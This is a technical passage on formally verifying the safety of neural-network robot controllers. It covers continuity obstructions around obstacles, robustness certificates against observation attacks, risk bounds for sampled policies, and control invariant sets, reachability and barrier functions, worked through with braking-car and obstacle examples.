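The gap in front of the obstacle causes a problem that discrete policies don't have. Suppose the controller steers left, with $f(x_L) = -0.3$, when the robot is slightly left of the obstacle's centre, and right, with $f(x_R) = 0.3$, when it is slightly to the right. Both commands are safe. If the input region is a box containing $x_L$ and $x_R$, it also contains every state on the straight line between them. A ReLU network is continuous, because its linear pieces join without jumps, so the steering angle must take every value from −0.3 to 0.3 along that line. Where the angle equals 0, the robot drives straight at the obstacle.

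The same argument applies to any continuous controller and any connected region, meaning a region where any two points are joined by a path inside it. The outputs over such a region also form a connected set, so they must lie in a single piece of $\mathcal{S}$. If going straight is unsafe throughout the region, the controller must steer in the same direction, left or right, everywhere in the region.

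Training can't remove the failure, but it can make it rare. If $y$ is the robot's offset from the obstacle's centre in metres and the controller steers by $u = 3y$, it commands a forbidden angle whenever the offset is below 6.7 centimetres. With $u = 100y$, cut off at the steering limits, it does so only when the offset is below 2 millimetres, and random tests would probably miss this. A discrete policy can avoid the problem. If it scores left as $-y$, right as $y$ and forward as −1, its choice jumps from left to right at $y = 0$, and the robot never drives forward for offsets under a metre.

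Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this result for closed-loop safety. Suppose a robot may start anywhere on a ring around a pillar and must reach an obstacle-free goal area by a fixed time. Under a continuous controller, neighbouring starting points lead to neighbouring positions at every later moment, if the robot's motion depends smoothly enough on its state and commands. The ring of positions therefore moves like a rubber band that can stretch but not tear. To end up inside the goal area, the band would have to cross the pillar, so at least one starting point leads to a collision. If the robot only starts on one side of the pillar, a continuous controller can still succeed by always passing it the same way, though this means some detours.

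In the researchers' simulations, a continuous controller seemed to satisfy the constraints when the car started from random positions, but failures appeared when it started within a centimetre of the centre line. They also tested a real mobile robot that approached a square obstacle at 0.3 metres per second. With a continuous controller, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started from the sides but hit it when it started from the centre.

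Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, apply the argument to robot policies that turn random noise into an action. They hold the state fixed and let the noise vary. If some noise values send the robot left and others send it right, the values in between produce forbidden actions, so the probability of an unsafe action is above zero. Their lower bound on this probability shows how much smoothness costs. For normally distributed noise and two equally likely sides, it implies a probability of at least

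$$2\Phi(W/L) - 1,$$

where $W$ is half the width of the forbidden band, $L$ is the most that the action can change per unit of noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $W = 0.2$ and $L = 1$, at least 16 per cent of the actions are unsafe. With $L = 10$, the minimum falls to 1.6 per cent.

### Ways around the obstruction

The simplest fix is to require the robot to pass on a fixed side, such as the right, whenever the obstacle is close. The safe output set is then a single interval, and a continuous network can satisfy the constraint, although some routes become longer.

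If the robot must be able to use both sides, the network can choose a side first and an angle second. Zou and colleagues propose a controller that produces several candidate commands, each with a probability, and the robot carries out the most probable one. Each candidate varies smoothly with the state, but the robot can switch abruptly from one to another. On the real robot, this controller avoided the obstacle from every starting position. Soh and Lim also recommend making a discrete choice before the continuous one. *Policy Optimization in Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Action Spaces via Mixed Gradients* (2026) describes a network of this form, with one candidate continuous action for each discrete option.

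A jump can cause trouble if the sensors are noisy. In *Hysteresis-Based RL* (2022), a policy trained to estimate the value of each action steered to one side or the other of an obstacle, but it crashed when starting from the centre with measurement noise of magnitude 0.1. Near the switching point, noise can change the chosen side from one step to the next, so the turns cancel out.

The remedy is hysteresis, which means the controller stores its chosen side and changes it only when the robot is clearly on the other side. With noise of up to 0.1, for instance, it might switch to the right only when the measured offset exceeds 0.15, and back to the left only when it falls below −0.15. Noise alone can't make it switch back and forth. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) proves that a controller with hysteresis can stay clear of an obstacle and reach its target. The stored side acts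 as an extra input with two possible values, like the previous advisory in ACAS Xu. It splits the input region into two disconnected parts, so the controller can steer left in one and right in the other.

If the controller also sets the speed, stopping connects the two halves of the safe set, because steering straight ahead is harmless at zero speed. A continuous controller can then pass the single-decision check by slowing to zero at the centre, but a robot that starts there will never leave.

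*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) reports a similar sticking point for controllers with a safety filter, a program that corrects unsafe commands. With one circular obstacle and a linear controller behind the filter, at least one such point is unavoidable. Before training, simulated runs from a whole region of starting positions got stuck at this point. After training, every simulated run reached the target.

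### Robustness certificates

Robustness to noise and attacks is different from safety. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave an early account of robustness certificates for both discrete and continuous actions. For a discrete policy, the certificate guarantees that the top-scoring action stays the same under every allowed perturbation. To obtain it, the method bounds each other action's score minus the original action's score and checks that no difference can be positive.

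A continuous output usually shifts at least slightly whenever the input does, so a guarantee of no change is out of reach. The certificate is instead a number $\delta$ that limits the change:

$$\|f(\hat{x}) - f(x)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every allowed perturbation } \hat{x} \text{ of } x.$$

Zhang and colleagues tested policies for the video game Pong against an attacker who could change each pixel by 1/255 of its range. They certified every action of one policy during the test games. An ordinarily trained policy scored 21, the maximum, without an attack and −21, the minimum, under attack. Another policy, trained with a variant of their method, kept its score of 21 under attack, but the certificate covered none of its actions, so a different attack might still have lowered its score.

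None of these certificates shows that an action is safe, because a policy that drives into a wall at every reading within the sensor error still counts as robust.

For a continuous controller, the size of a change in output matters less than where it starts. A change of only 0.02, from 0.49 to 0.51, breaks a speed limit of 0.5, while a change from 0.10 to 0.45 is harmless. In front of the obstacle, changing the steering from 0.21 to 0.19 causes a collision, but changing it from 0.25 to 0.60 does not.

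A bound on the change becomes a safety proof if the original command is far enough from the edge of the safe set. For a polytope, it is enough that

$$c_i \cdot f(x) + \delta\,\|c_i\| \le d_i \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $\|c_i\|$ is the ordinary length of the vector. Take the inequality $v + 4\omega \le 5.6$ and the command $(3, 0.5)$. The weighted sum is 5, which leaves a margin of 0.6, and the length of $(1, 4)$ is about 4.12. The command therefore can't cross this face if $\delta$ is at most 0.145. The test may reject a safe controller, because it assumes that the command moves in the worst possible direction. Maximising the weighted sum over the perturbed inputs avoids that assumption.

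### The actions an attacker can induce

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, built on this work with a definition that covers both kinds of action. Let $B(x)$ be the set of observations that an attacker can produce when the true state is $x$, and let $\pi(\hat{x})$ be the action that the policy takes when it observes $\hat{x}$. The attacker can induce the actions

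$$A_{\text{adv}}(x) = \{\pi(\hat{x}) : \hat{x} \in B(x)\}.$$

The discrete certificate of Zhang and colleagues in effect proves that this set contains only one action. In the continuous case, $\delta$ limits how far the set extends from the original command.

Since the exact set is hard to compute, Liang and colleagues over-approximate it with bounds on the network's outputs. For a discrete policy, they bound the probability of each action and keep every action that could be the most probable. The same procedure works with scores. If forward scores between 0.9 and 1.3, left between 0.4 and 0.8, and right between 1.2 and 1.9, then only forward and right remain, because left can never score as high as right's minimum of 1.2. For a continuous controller, the over-approximation is the box of all commands between the lower and upper bounds. If the speed $v$ lies between 2 and 4 and the turn rate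 $\omega$ between 0.5 and 1, the box contains the command $(4, 1)$, which breaks the limit $v\omega \le 2$, even if the controller always slows down to turn.

The policy is safe under attack if $A_{\text{adv}}(x)$ contains no unsafe action or, in the continuous case, lies inside $\mathcal{S}(x)$. The safe set must be the one for the true state, because the attacker changes what the robot observes but not where it is. Suppose the toy controller is 0.06 metres from an obstacle, but its sensor reads 0.08 metres and it drives at 0.08 metres per second. That speed is below the limit of 0.1 for the observed distance but above the limit of 0.075 for the true distance.

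Liang and colleagues also argue that checking each decision for robustness is not enough. In their example, two policies both reach home when nobody attacks, but one takes a route close to a bomb, where a tiny change of action is disastrous. They therefore estimate the lowest total reward a policy could receive if an attacker picked the worst action in $A_{\text{adv}}$ at every step, and train the policy to raise that minimum. On a simulated walking robot, this gave 20 per cent more reward under the strongest attack than the best earlier method, with about half the training data.

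This estimate guides training but doesn't certify a whole run. Zhang and colleagues had already noted that exact certification quickly becomes impractical. If $n$ steps of a run each leave $m$ possible actions, a verifier may have to follow $m^n$ runs (their appendix prints $n^m$). Ten steps with three possible actions each give 59,049 runs. With continuous actions, the number of possible runs is infinite, so a proof needs a bound on how the surroundings respond to every command in the set.

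## Policies that sample their actions

The policies described so far return one action for each input. Many training methods instead produce a network whose outputs define a probability distribution over actions. During training, the program samples from this distribution to try different actions in the same situation. After training, engineers can keep sampling or have the robot always take the most probable action, and the ranking condition covers only the second choice.

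Suppose only left is safe, and a policy gives left a probability of 0.34 and forward and right 0.33 each. The policy passes the check because left ranks highest. A robot that takes the top-ranked action turns left, but one that samples its action from these probabilities does something unsafe 66 per cent of the time.

### Top action or sampled action

Liang and colleagues say the usual practice is to sample actions during training and act deterministically afterwards. For continuous controllers, *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) calls this "switching off the noise". Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, add that this is often required in real applications for reliability, safety and traceability. Removing the noise can also improve performance.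 In *Critic Regularized Regression* (2020), it rarely made performance worse, and noise had a marked effect on simulated humanoids, whose task ends when they fall.

Sampling can still be useful after training, in adversarial environments or when a policy needs to break symmetries (Bacci and Parker, 2022, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*). For example, the TurtleBot that alternated between right and left turns forever might have escaped if it had sometimes taken its second most probable action.

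The two modes can differ completely in safety. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained a policy for a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. The probability of ever colliding was 0 if the policy always took its top action and 1 if it sampled. There was no time limit, so even a small chance of collision could eventually become a certainty. The modes gave the same results in two other tasks, including a grid world with two moving obstacles, where the probability of a collision within 100 steps was 0.84 either way.

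### Limiting the probability of unsafe actions

For a sampled policy, the constraint should limit the total probability of the unsafe action set $U$. With $p_a(x)$ as the probability of action $a$ at input $x$, and $\delta$ as the accepted risk, it reads

$$\text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}:\quad \sum_{u \in U} p_u(x) \le \delta.$$

If $\delta$ is small, this condition is stronger than the ranking condition. With $m$ permitted actions, the most probable one has probability at least $(1-\delta)/m$, and each unsafe action has probability at most $\delta$. The top action is therefore safe whenever $\delta < 1/(m+1)$.

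Most discrete policies compute their probabilities from the scores with the softmax function:

$$p_a = \frac{e^{f_a}}{\sum_b e^{f_b}}.$$

Exponentials are always positive, so every action has a nonzero probability, and $\delta$ can't be zero unless a mask removes the unsafe actions. The scale of the scores now matters. If two actions score 2 and 0, the second has a probability of 12 per cent, but doubling both scores reduces it to 1.8 per cent.

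Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the sum:

$$\frac{p_u}{p_a} = e^{f_u - f_a}.$$

A limit on this ratio is therefore a linear inequality in the scores. To require that forward be at most 1 per cent as likely as left, the engineer writes $f_{\text{forward}} - f_{\text{left}} \le \ln 0.01$, where $\ln 0.01 \approx -4.61$. A verifier can check this the same way it checks a ranking condition with a margin.

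The limit on the total is not linear. If left is the only permitted action, dividing the total unsafe probability by left's probability turns the limit into

$$\sum_{u \in U} e^{f_u - f_{\text{left}}} \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, if forward and right both score 4.7 below left, their total probability is 1.8 per cent, which is too high. If right instead scores 9 below left, the total is 0.9 per cent, which is acceptable. Whether a gap of 4.7 is enough for forward therefore depends on right's score, so fixed limits on the gap between each pair of scores cannot express the constraint exactly.

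Fixed limits can still be sufficient. With $k$ unsafe actions, the risk is at most $\delta$ if each unsafe action scores at least $\ln(k(1-\delta)/\delta)$ below the best permitted action. For two unsafe actions and a risk limit of 1 per cent, this margin is 5.29. The test is simple, but it rejects the acceptable policy with gaps of 4.7 and 9 because 4.7 is below the margin.

A verifier can also bound the probabilities themselves. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, observe that most earlier work stopped at the scores and rarely treated the softmax outputs. They write each probability in terms of score differences, so that upper limits $d_j$ on the differences $f_j - f_a$ give

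$$p_a \ge \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne a} e^{d_j}}.$$

They then derive curved bounds that are tighter than the straight-line bounds in earlier work.

Bounding the differences between scores directly matters even more for sampling than for ranking. In the earlier example, left always scores 0.5 more than forward, so forward's probability is always 38 per cent. Separate bounds on the two scores show only that it lies between 0.003 and 99.99 per cent.

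### Means and standard deviations

A continuous controller that samples its actions usually outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, and draws its command from the normal distribution they define. Suppose the mean is 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the upper limit is 1.0. The mean is safe, but the limit is two standard deviations above it, so about 2.3 per cent of the samples exceed the limit.

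To keep the risk at or below $\varepsilon$ for an upper limit $h$, the controller needs

$$\mu(x) + z_\varepsilon\,\sigma(x) \le h, \qquad z_\varepsilon = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \varepsilon),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a risk of 1 per cent, $z_\varepsilon$ is 2.33. With a deviation of 0.1, the mean may then be at most 0.77.

The action is drawn at random, but, as *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) points out, its mean and standard deviation are fixed functions of the state, so together they can be treated as the output of a deterministic policy. A verifier can maximise $\mu + z_\varepsilon\sigma$ over the input region, as it would the linear expression for a face of a polytope. Networks often output the logarithm of the standard deviation, however, so the verifier must again handle an exponential. If the standard deviation is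 the same in every state, as in many implementations, the bound on $\mu + z_\varepsilon\sigma$ reduces to a stricter limit on the mean.

For a polytope with $r$ faces, the engineer can give each face a share $\varepsilon/r$ of the risk, and the total can't exceed $\varepsilon$. Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*, use this argument to keep the future states of a linear system inside a polytope. Applied to commands with independent noise in each output, it gives

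$$c_i \cdot \mu + z_{\varepsilon/r} \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j c_{ij}^2 \sigma_j^2} \le d_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The robot whose wheels slip above 0.2 metres per second has a safe set with three faces, so a total risk of 3 per cent allows 1 per cent for each. If a command has a mean speed of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a mean turn rate of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the right wheel's mean speed is 0.14. The left side of that wheel's inequality is 0.184, which is within the limit. Doubling the standard deviation of the turn rate to 0.4 raises the left side to 0.218, so the command fails the test although its mean hasn't changed.

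Random noise doesn't remove the obstruction for safe sets with a gap. Suppose steering angles from −0.2 to 0.2 are forbidden. When the mean angle passes through 0, 95 per cent of the samples are unsafe with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 31 per cent with 0.5.

### Clipping and squashing

Samples from a normal distribution can take any value, but every motor has a limited range. The software therefore either clips the sample, replacing any value outside that range with the nearest limit, or squashes it with a smooth function. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced a widely used training algorithm, applies the hyperbolic tangent to the sample $u$, so the action $a = \tanh(u)$ always lies between −1 and 1.

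Both methods guarantee that the command stays within the motor's range. If that range is also the safe set, no sample can be unsafe. If the motor can reach 1.5 but the safe limit is 1.0, clipping at 1.5 leaves the same 2.3 per cent of commands above 1.0 and only changes the most extreme ones to 1.5. Clipping each output separately also can't enforce a limit on a combination of outputs, such as speed times turn rate.

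If the policy squashes its samples with tanh, a command exceeds $h$ exactly when the original sample exceeds $\tanh^{-1}(h)$, because tanh is an increasing function. The condition therefore becomes $\mu + z_\varepsilon\sigma \le \tanh^{-1}(h)$. For a limit of 0.9, the right side is 1.47. If the samples have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 before squashing, switching off the noise gives a safe command of 0.83, but 8.7 per cent of the sampled commands exceed the limit.

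The squashed mean may not be a typical command. *Rethinking Soft Actor-Critic in High-Dimensional Action Spaces* (2024) describes how tanh distorts the distribution and affects which action the policy selects. For example, if the distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before tanh is applied, the most probable commands are near −0.96 and 0.96, but the policy outputs 0 when the noise is switched off. An engineer who checks "the most probable action" has to know whether the software executes one of those commands or the squashed mean.

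Training can also push a policy towards the ends of the range. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, note that training algorithms usually ignore the clipping. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, examined a policy that controls 80 muscles of a simulated walking model, with every command clipped to between 0 and 1. About 89 per cent of the commands were within 0.05 of one end, so a safe set from 0.05 to 0.95 would exclude them. With the noise removed, 84 per cent were still there, so noise was not the only cause. The mean was outside the range in 82 per cent of cases. The verifier therefore has to include the clipping, which two ReLU layers can represent, because a check of the raw mean would cover values that the muscles never receive.

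With tanh in place of clipping, many commands were still near the ends of their range. The share was 71 per cent when training rewarded randomness measured before the tanh, 30 per cent with no reward for randomness, and 19 per cent when training rewarded randomness in the executed commands.

### Risk over many steps

A risk that looks negligible for one decision can be large for a run. If each step has a probability of 0.001 of an unsafe action and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one unsafe action in 100 steps is

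$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{100} \approx 9.5\%.$$

The steps need not be independent if the upper limit of 0.001 holds in every state the robot can reach. Each step is then safe with a probability of at least 0.999, whatever happened before, so the risk over the run is at most 9.5 per cent. If the limit holds only on average at each step, adding the steps' risks still gives an upper limit of 10 per cent.

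The walking model of He and colleagues receives 250 commands per second. At a risk of 0.001 per step, its cumulative risk would reach 9.5 per cent after 0.4 seconds, or 100 steps, and 92 per cent after ten seconds. To keep the risk of a 100-step run at 1 per cent, the risk per step has to be about 0.0001. The table shows what such reductions require in the examples above.

| Risk per step | Risk over 100 independent steps | Score margin with two unsafe actions | Highest mean for limit 1.0 and deviation 0.1 |
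|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | 5.29 | 0.77 |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 7.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.90 | 0.63 |

In the discrete case, each tenfold reduction in the probability of an unsafe action adds about 2.3 to the required margin. For the continuous controller, each tenfold reduction adds less than the one before, because the tails of a normal distribution thin out quickly. This makes the result sensitive to the assumption that the noise is normal.

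Pfrommer and colleagues express the accumulated risk as an expected count of at most $\varepsilon T$ unsafe states in $T$ training steps, where $\varepsilon$ is the risk per step. In their simulated quadrotor experiment, they also shrank the safe set slightly to leave room for recovery, and had no violations in a million steps.

Another approach limits the risk of the whole run directly. *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) requires the probability that all $N$ steps are safe to be at least $1-\delta$. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives each action a cost and requires the discounted total cost of a run to stay within a limit with a chosen probability. If unsafe actions have cost 1, safe actions have cost 0 and the limit is 0, a run stays within the limit only if it contains no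 unsafe actions. Both formulations allow some steps to be riskier than others, but checking a single decision is no longer enough to tell whether a policy meets the requirement.

### Proving a limit for the whole run

Bacci and Parker developed a method for proving such limits. They assume a finite list of actions and a known model of how each action changes the state. They aim to show that, from every starting state, the probability of reaching a failure state within $k$ steps is below a chosen threshold.

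Since there are infinitely many states, Bacci and Parker group them into cells, which are polytopes. For each cell, a mixed-integer linear program finds the lowest and highest score of every action, and the softmax converts these into a lower and an upper probability. If the interval between these probabilities is too wide for some action, they sample 1,000 states in the cell and use the probabilities at those states to choose where to split the cell in two. They also over-approximate where each action leads.

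The result is a finite model in which every transition has an interval of probabilities instead of a single number. A model checker, a program that computes the probability of events in such models, finds the highest failure probability that the intervals allow. For instance, if an unsafe action has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 at each of two steps, the calculation uses 0.3 both times and gives $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$. This is an upper bound on the true probability, which may be much lower.

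They tested the method on three tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons each. For an inverted pendulum, they proved a failure probability of at most 0.057 over six steps. For one car following another, the lowest upper bound on the probability of a collision within seven steps was 0.031, which took two and a half hours to compute. A coarser division of the same problem took half an hour and gave 0.62, so a high bound may reflect the approximation more than the policy. These horizons were typically the longest they could check in three hours.

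In the third task, the policy hits a ball to keep it bouncing, and the bound was 0.0 over 20 steps. A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so unless the figure is rounded, no sequence of actions could have stopped the ball in that time, and even a poor policy would have passed.

Gross and Spieker avoid analysing the network, because methods like this one scale poorly to large networks. Their program starts from an initial state, asks the policy for its probabilities, and follows every action with a probability above zero. It calculates the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ as

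$$P(s, s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, T(s, a, s'),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the policy's probability of action $a$, and $T$ is the probability that this action leads to $s'$. If the policy moves up with a probability of 0.3 and this leads to a certain state with a probability of 0.2, it contributes 0.06. A model checker then computes the probability of failure for the resulting model. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) applies the same construction to policies that run on quantum circuits.

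The method works with networks of any size, but states and actions must be discrete. Sampling also enlarges the model. For Crazy Climber, following only the top action produced 8,192 states and took about two and a half minutes, while following every possible action produced 40,960 states and took 22 minutes.

The step-by-step methods that Marzari and colleagues list as probabilistic estimate how likely an unsafe decision is when the input is uncertain, rather than when the action is sampled. A result of 1 per cent could mean that the policy always makes an unsafe decision on 1 per cent of the input region. A 1 per cent limit on a sampled policy allows unsafe decisions anywhere in the region, but at most once in a hundred draws on average.

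## Working out which actions are safe in a state

An engineer can't decide whether to ban an action by looking at the action alone, because people define harm by what happens to the system. For example, a collision is a state in which a car and an obstacle occupy the same space. The engineer therefore has to derive the safe actions from the harmful states and a model of how each action changes the state.

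### Avoiding harm now and later

An action can cause no harm before the next decision but make later harm unavoidable, so forbidding only the actions that cause harm before the next decision is not enough. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second towards a wall 15 metres away. It makes one decision per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared at most. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it covers 11 metres in the next second and does not hit the wall. It is then 4 metres from the wall at 12 metres per second and needs 14.4 metres to stop, so it can no longer avoid the crash.

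The TurtleBot stands still after every step and can always turn on the spot, so driving forward is safe whenever the step itself is free of obstacles. A system with momentum needs a stricter definition, under which an action is safe in a state if it causes no harm before the next decision and leaves the system able to keep avoiding harm.

An engineer usually can't identify all of these actions. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore distinguish the safe actions of a state $x$ from the smaller set that a given check can prove safe:

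$$A_{\text{prov}}(x) \subseteq A_{\text{safe}}(x) \subseteq A,$$

where $A$ contains all actions. The check may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one. For a discrete policy, the unsafe action set $U$ then consists of every listed action outside $A_{\text{prov}}(x)$. For a continuous controller, $A_{\text{prov}}(x)$ is the safe output set $\mathcal{S}(x)$.

How many safe actions the check rejects depends on the model. The model can be simpler than the real system, but it must cover all of that system's safety-relevant behaviour, including under disturbances. Suppose the brakes can slow the car at 5 metres per second squared, but the engineer can only guarantee 4. At 10 metres per second and 11 metres from the wall, full braking is safe because the car stops in 10 metres. The check must use the guaranteed figure, which gives a stopping distance of 12.5 metres, so it finds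 no provably safe action. Krasowski and colleagues consider provable safety unachievable without a model that covers the real behaviour.

A parked car can't avoid a lorry that drives into it, so if the model allows for such a lorry, no action is safe. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often weaken the requirement to "legal" or "passive" safety, under which the controller is not at fault for unavoidable harm that other road users cause.

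### Control invariant sets

The definition of a safe action refers to all later actions, so checking it directly would mean looking ahead without end. A control invariant set makes one step of lookahead enough. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, define it as a set of states in which some control law can keep the system for ever. Let $F(x, a)$ be the set of states that may follow when the system takes action $a$ in state $x$. A set $\mathcal{C}$ is control invariant if

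$$\text{for every } x \in \mathcal{C} \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } F(x,a) \subseteq \mathcal{C}.$$

If $\mathcal{C}$ contains no harmful states, the engineer can permit exactly the actions that lead back into it:

$$A_{\text{prov}}(x) = \{a \in A : F(x,a) \subseteq \mathcal{C}\}.$$

Induction shows that this keeps the system safe at every decision step. If the system is in $\mathcal{C}$ at step $k$, at least one action is permitted, because $\mathcal{C}$ is control invariant. Every permitted action leads to a next state in $\mathcal{C}$, so the same argument applies at step $k+1$. A system that starts in $\mathcal{C}$ is therefore never in a harmful state at a decision step. The model must separately rule out harm between decisions, such as passing through a thin obstacle.

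The argument holds however the policy chooses among the permitted actions. If a verifier proves the single-decision constraint $f(x) \in A_{\text{prov}}(x)$ for every $x \in \mathcal{C}$, it has also proved closed-loop safety, because $\mathcal{C}$ already contains all the necessary information about the future.

A system can have many control invariant sets, and a small one permits few actions. For the car, the states in which it stands still form such a set, but the only action it permits is to stay put. The largest control invariant set without harmful states permits every safe action.

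### The braking car

For the car facing a wall, the largest set contains every state in which it can still stop in time. With speed $v$, distance $d$ and strongest braking $b$, these are the states with $v^2/(2b) \le d$. Suppose the car holds an acceleration $u$ for the decision interval $T$. It travels $vT + uT^2/2$ and reaches the speed $v + uT$, from which it must still be able to stop. The acceleration is therefore safe when

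$$vT + \frac{uT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+uT)^2}{2b} \le d \qquad (\text{for } v + uT \ge 0).$$

If the car comes to a halt within the interval and stays there, its stopping distance $v^2/(2|u|)$ must be at most $d$.

With $v = 10$, $b = 5$ and $T = 1$, the condition becomes $20 + 2.5u + 0.1u^2 \le d$. If the policy chooses from the list −5, −2, 0 and +2, we can insert the options one after another. They need distances of 10, 15.4, 20 and 25.4 metres respectively. If the controller can output any acceleration, we have to solve the inequality for $u$ instead. The largest safe acceleration is

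$$u_{\max} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\sqrt{\frac{b^2T^2}{4} + b\,(2d - vT)} - \frac{bT}{2} - v\right),$$

and every value from $-b$ up to this limit is safe.

| Distance to the wall (m) | Safe accelerations (m/s²) | Safe options from the list |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | −5 to 2.21 | −5, −2, 0, +2 |
| 20 | −5 to 0 | −5, −2, 0 |
| 17 | −5 to −1.26 | −5, −2 |
| 15 | −5 to −2.19 | −5 |
| 10 | −5 | −5 |
| below 10 | none | none |

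At 15 metres, the continuous controller can brake gently at 2.19, but the discrete policy has to brake at full strength because its −2 option misses the limit by 40 centimetres. More closely spaced braking options would reduce the excess braking.

Whether an action is safe depends on the decision interval as well as the brakes. At 10 metres per second, coasting is safe at a distance of 20 metres or more with one decision per second, and at 11 metres or more with ten.

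The inequality leads to different tasks for the verifier. For the discrete policy, it determines where each option is unsafe. The option −2, for example, is unsafe at speeds of 2 or more when

$$d < v - 1 + \frac{(v-2)^2}{10}.$$

The region where the action −2 is unsafe has a curved edge, so an engineer has to cover it with boxes. The boxes also include some states where −2 is safe, and the action is banned there too. Inside each box, the constraint is an ordinary comparison of scores.

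For the continuous controller, the curve is in the constraint itself, because $u_{\max}$ contains a square root and changes with the input. A straight line can replace it. At 10 metres per second and between 10 and 20 metres from the wall, the limit

$$u \le \frac{d - 20}{2}$$

is always at least as strict as the exact one, and never more than 0.32 stricter. At 15 metres, for instance, it allows −2.5 instead of −2.19. Over a range of speeds, flat pieces can approximate the limit from below in the same way.

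### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The car's safe set has a simple formula because full braking is always the best way for it to stay safe. No single action is always best for an aircraft or a walking robot, so engineers need a more general method to find their safe sets.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set numerically. It assigns each state a value $V(x)$, the smallest clearance that ever occurs if the controller acts optimally and the disturbances are as bad as possible. The safe set consists of the states with $V(x) \ge 0$. For the braking car without disturbances, $V = d - v^2/(2b)$. For most systems, a program approximates $V$ by solving a partial differential equation on a grid of states.

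The resulting table works for both discrete policies and continuous controllers. To test an action, the program predicts the next state and looks up its value in the table. For a discrete policy, the program tests each available action, while for a continuous controller it searches for the boundary between safe and unsafe commands. A strict proof also requires a bound on the grid's numerical error.

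The size of the grid limits the method to systems with few state variables. With 100 points per variable, each added variable multiplies the number of grid points by 100. The car's two variables need 10,000 points, while a drone described only by its position and velocity in three dimensions has six variables and needs a trillion.

### Control barrier functions

With a control barrier function, the engineer proposes a formula for the safe set instead of computing it on a grid. The function $h$ is at least zero on the safe set and negative outside it. The controller must keep $h$ from falling too fast:

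$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, $h$ may fall quickly. At the edge, where $h = 0$, it may not fall at all.

Many vehicles and robots are control-affine, which means that their rate of change depends linearly on the command: $\dot x = p(x) + q(x)u$. The condition then reads

$$\nabla h(x) \cdot q(x)\,u \;\ge\; -\alpha h(x) - \nabla h(x) \cdot p(x),$$

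where $\nabla h$ is the gradient of $h$. In a fixed state, this is one linear inequality in $u$. The permitted commands form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the limits of the motors cut it down to a polytope. A nonlinear safety problem thus gives each state a simple safe output set.

For the car, $h = d - v^2/(2b)$ works, and the condition becomes $u \le b(\alpha h/v - 1)$. With $\alpha = 1$ and a speed of 10 metres per second, the condition simplifies to $u \le (d-20)/2$, the same straight line as before.

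The line is safe everywhere only if the car adjusts its acceleration continuously. At 30 metres from the wall, the line allows an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared. After holding this for one second, the car is 17.5 metres from the wall and moving at 15 metres per second, but it needs 22.5 metres to stop. A controller that decides at intervals therefore needs an extra margin.

Finding $h$ is the harder problem. In every state of the safe set, at least one command within the motors' limits must satisfy the condition. For the car, $h$ has to account for the stopping distance. Using only the distance, $h = d$, fails because $\dot h = -v$ does not contain the acceleration, so when the distance gets short, no command can restore the condition at once.

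Researchers have trained neural networks to serve as $h$, but the trained function then needs its own proof. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) say in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* that approaches based on barrier and related functions provide no practical formal guarantee for neural network controllers. Barrier certificates are the version for a fixed controller. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer write in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that verification of learned certificates in continuous time has not scaled beyond simple linear control functions.

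### Shrinking a set of boxes

Set-based methods find a control invariant set by elimination. Li and colleagues start with all harmless states, divided into boxes. For each box, their program searches for one command that takes every state in the box back into the current set. If it finds none, it splits the box and tries again, removing any pieces that still fail at a minimum size. Removing a box can leave other boxes without a command that keeps them in the set, so the program repeats the procedure until it has no more boxes to remove. The remaining set is control invariant.

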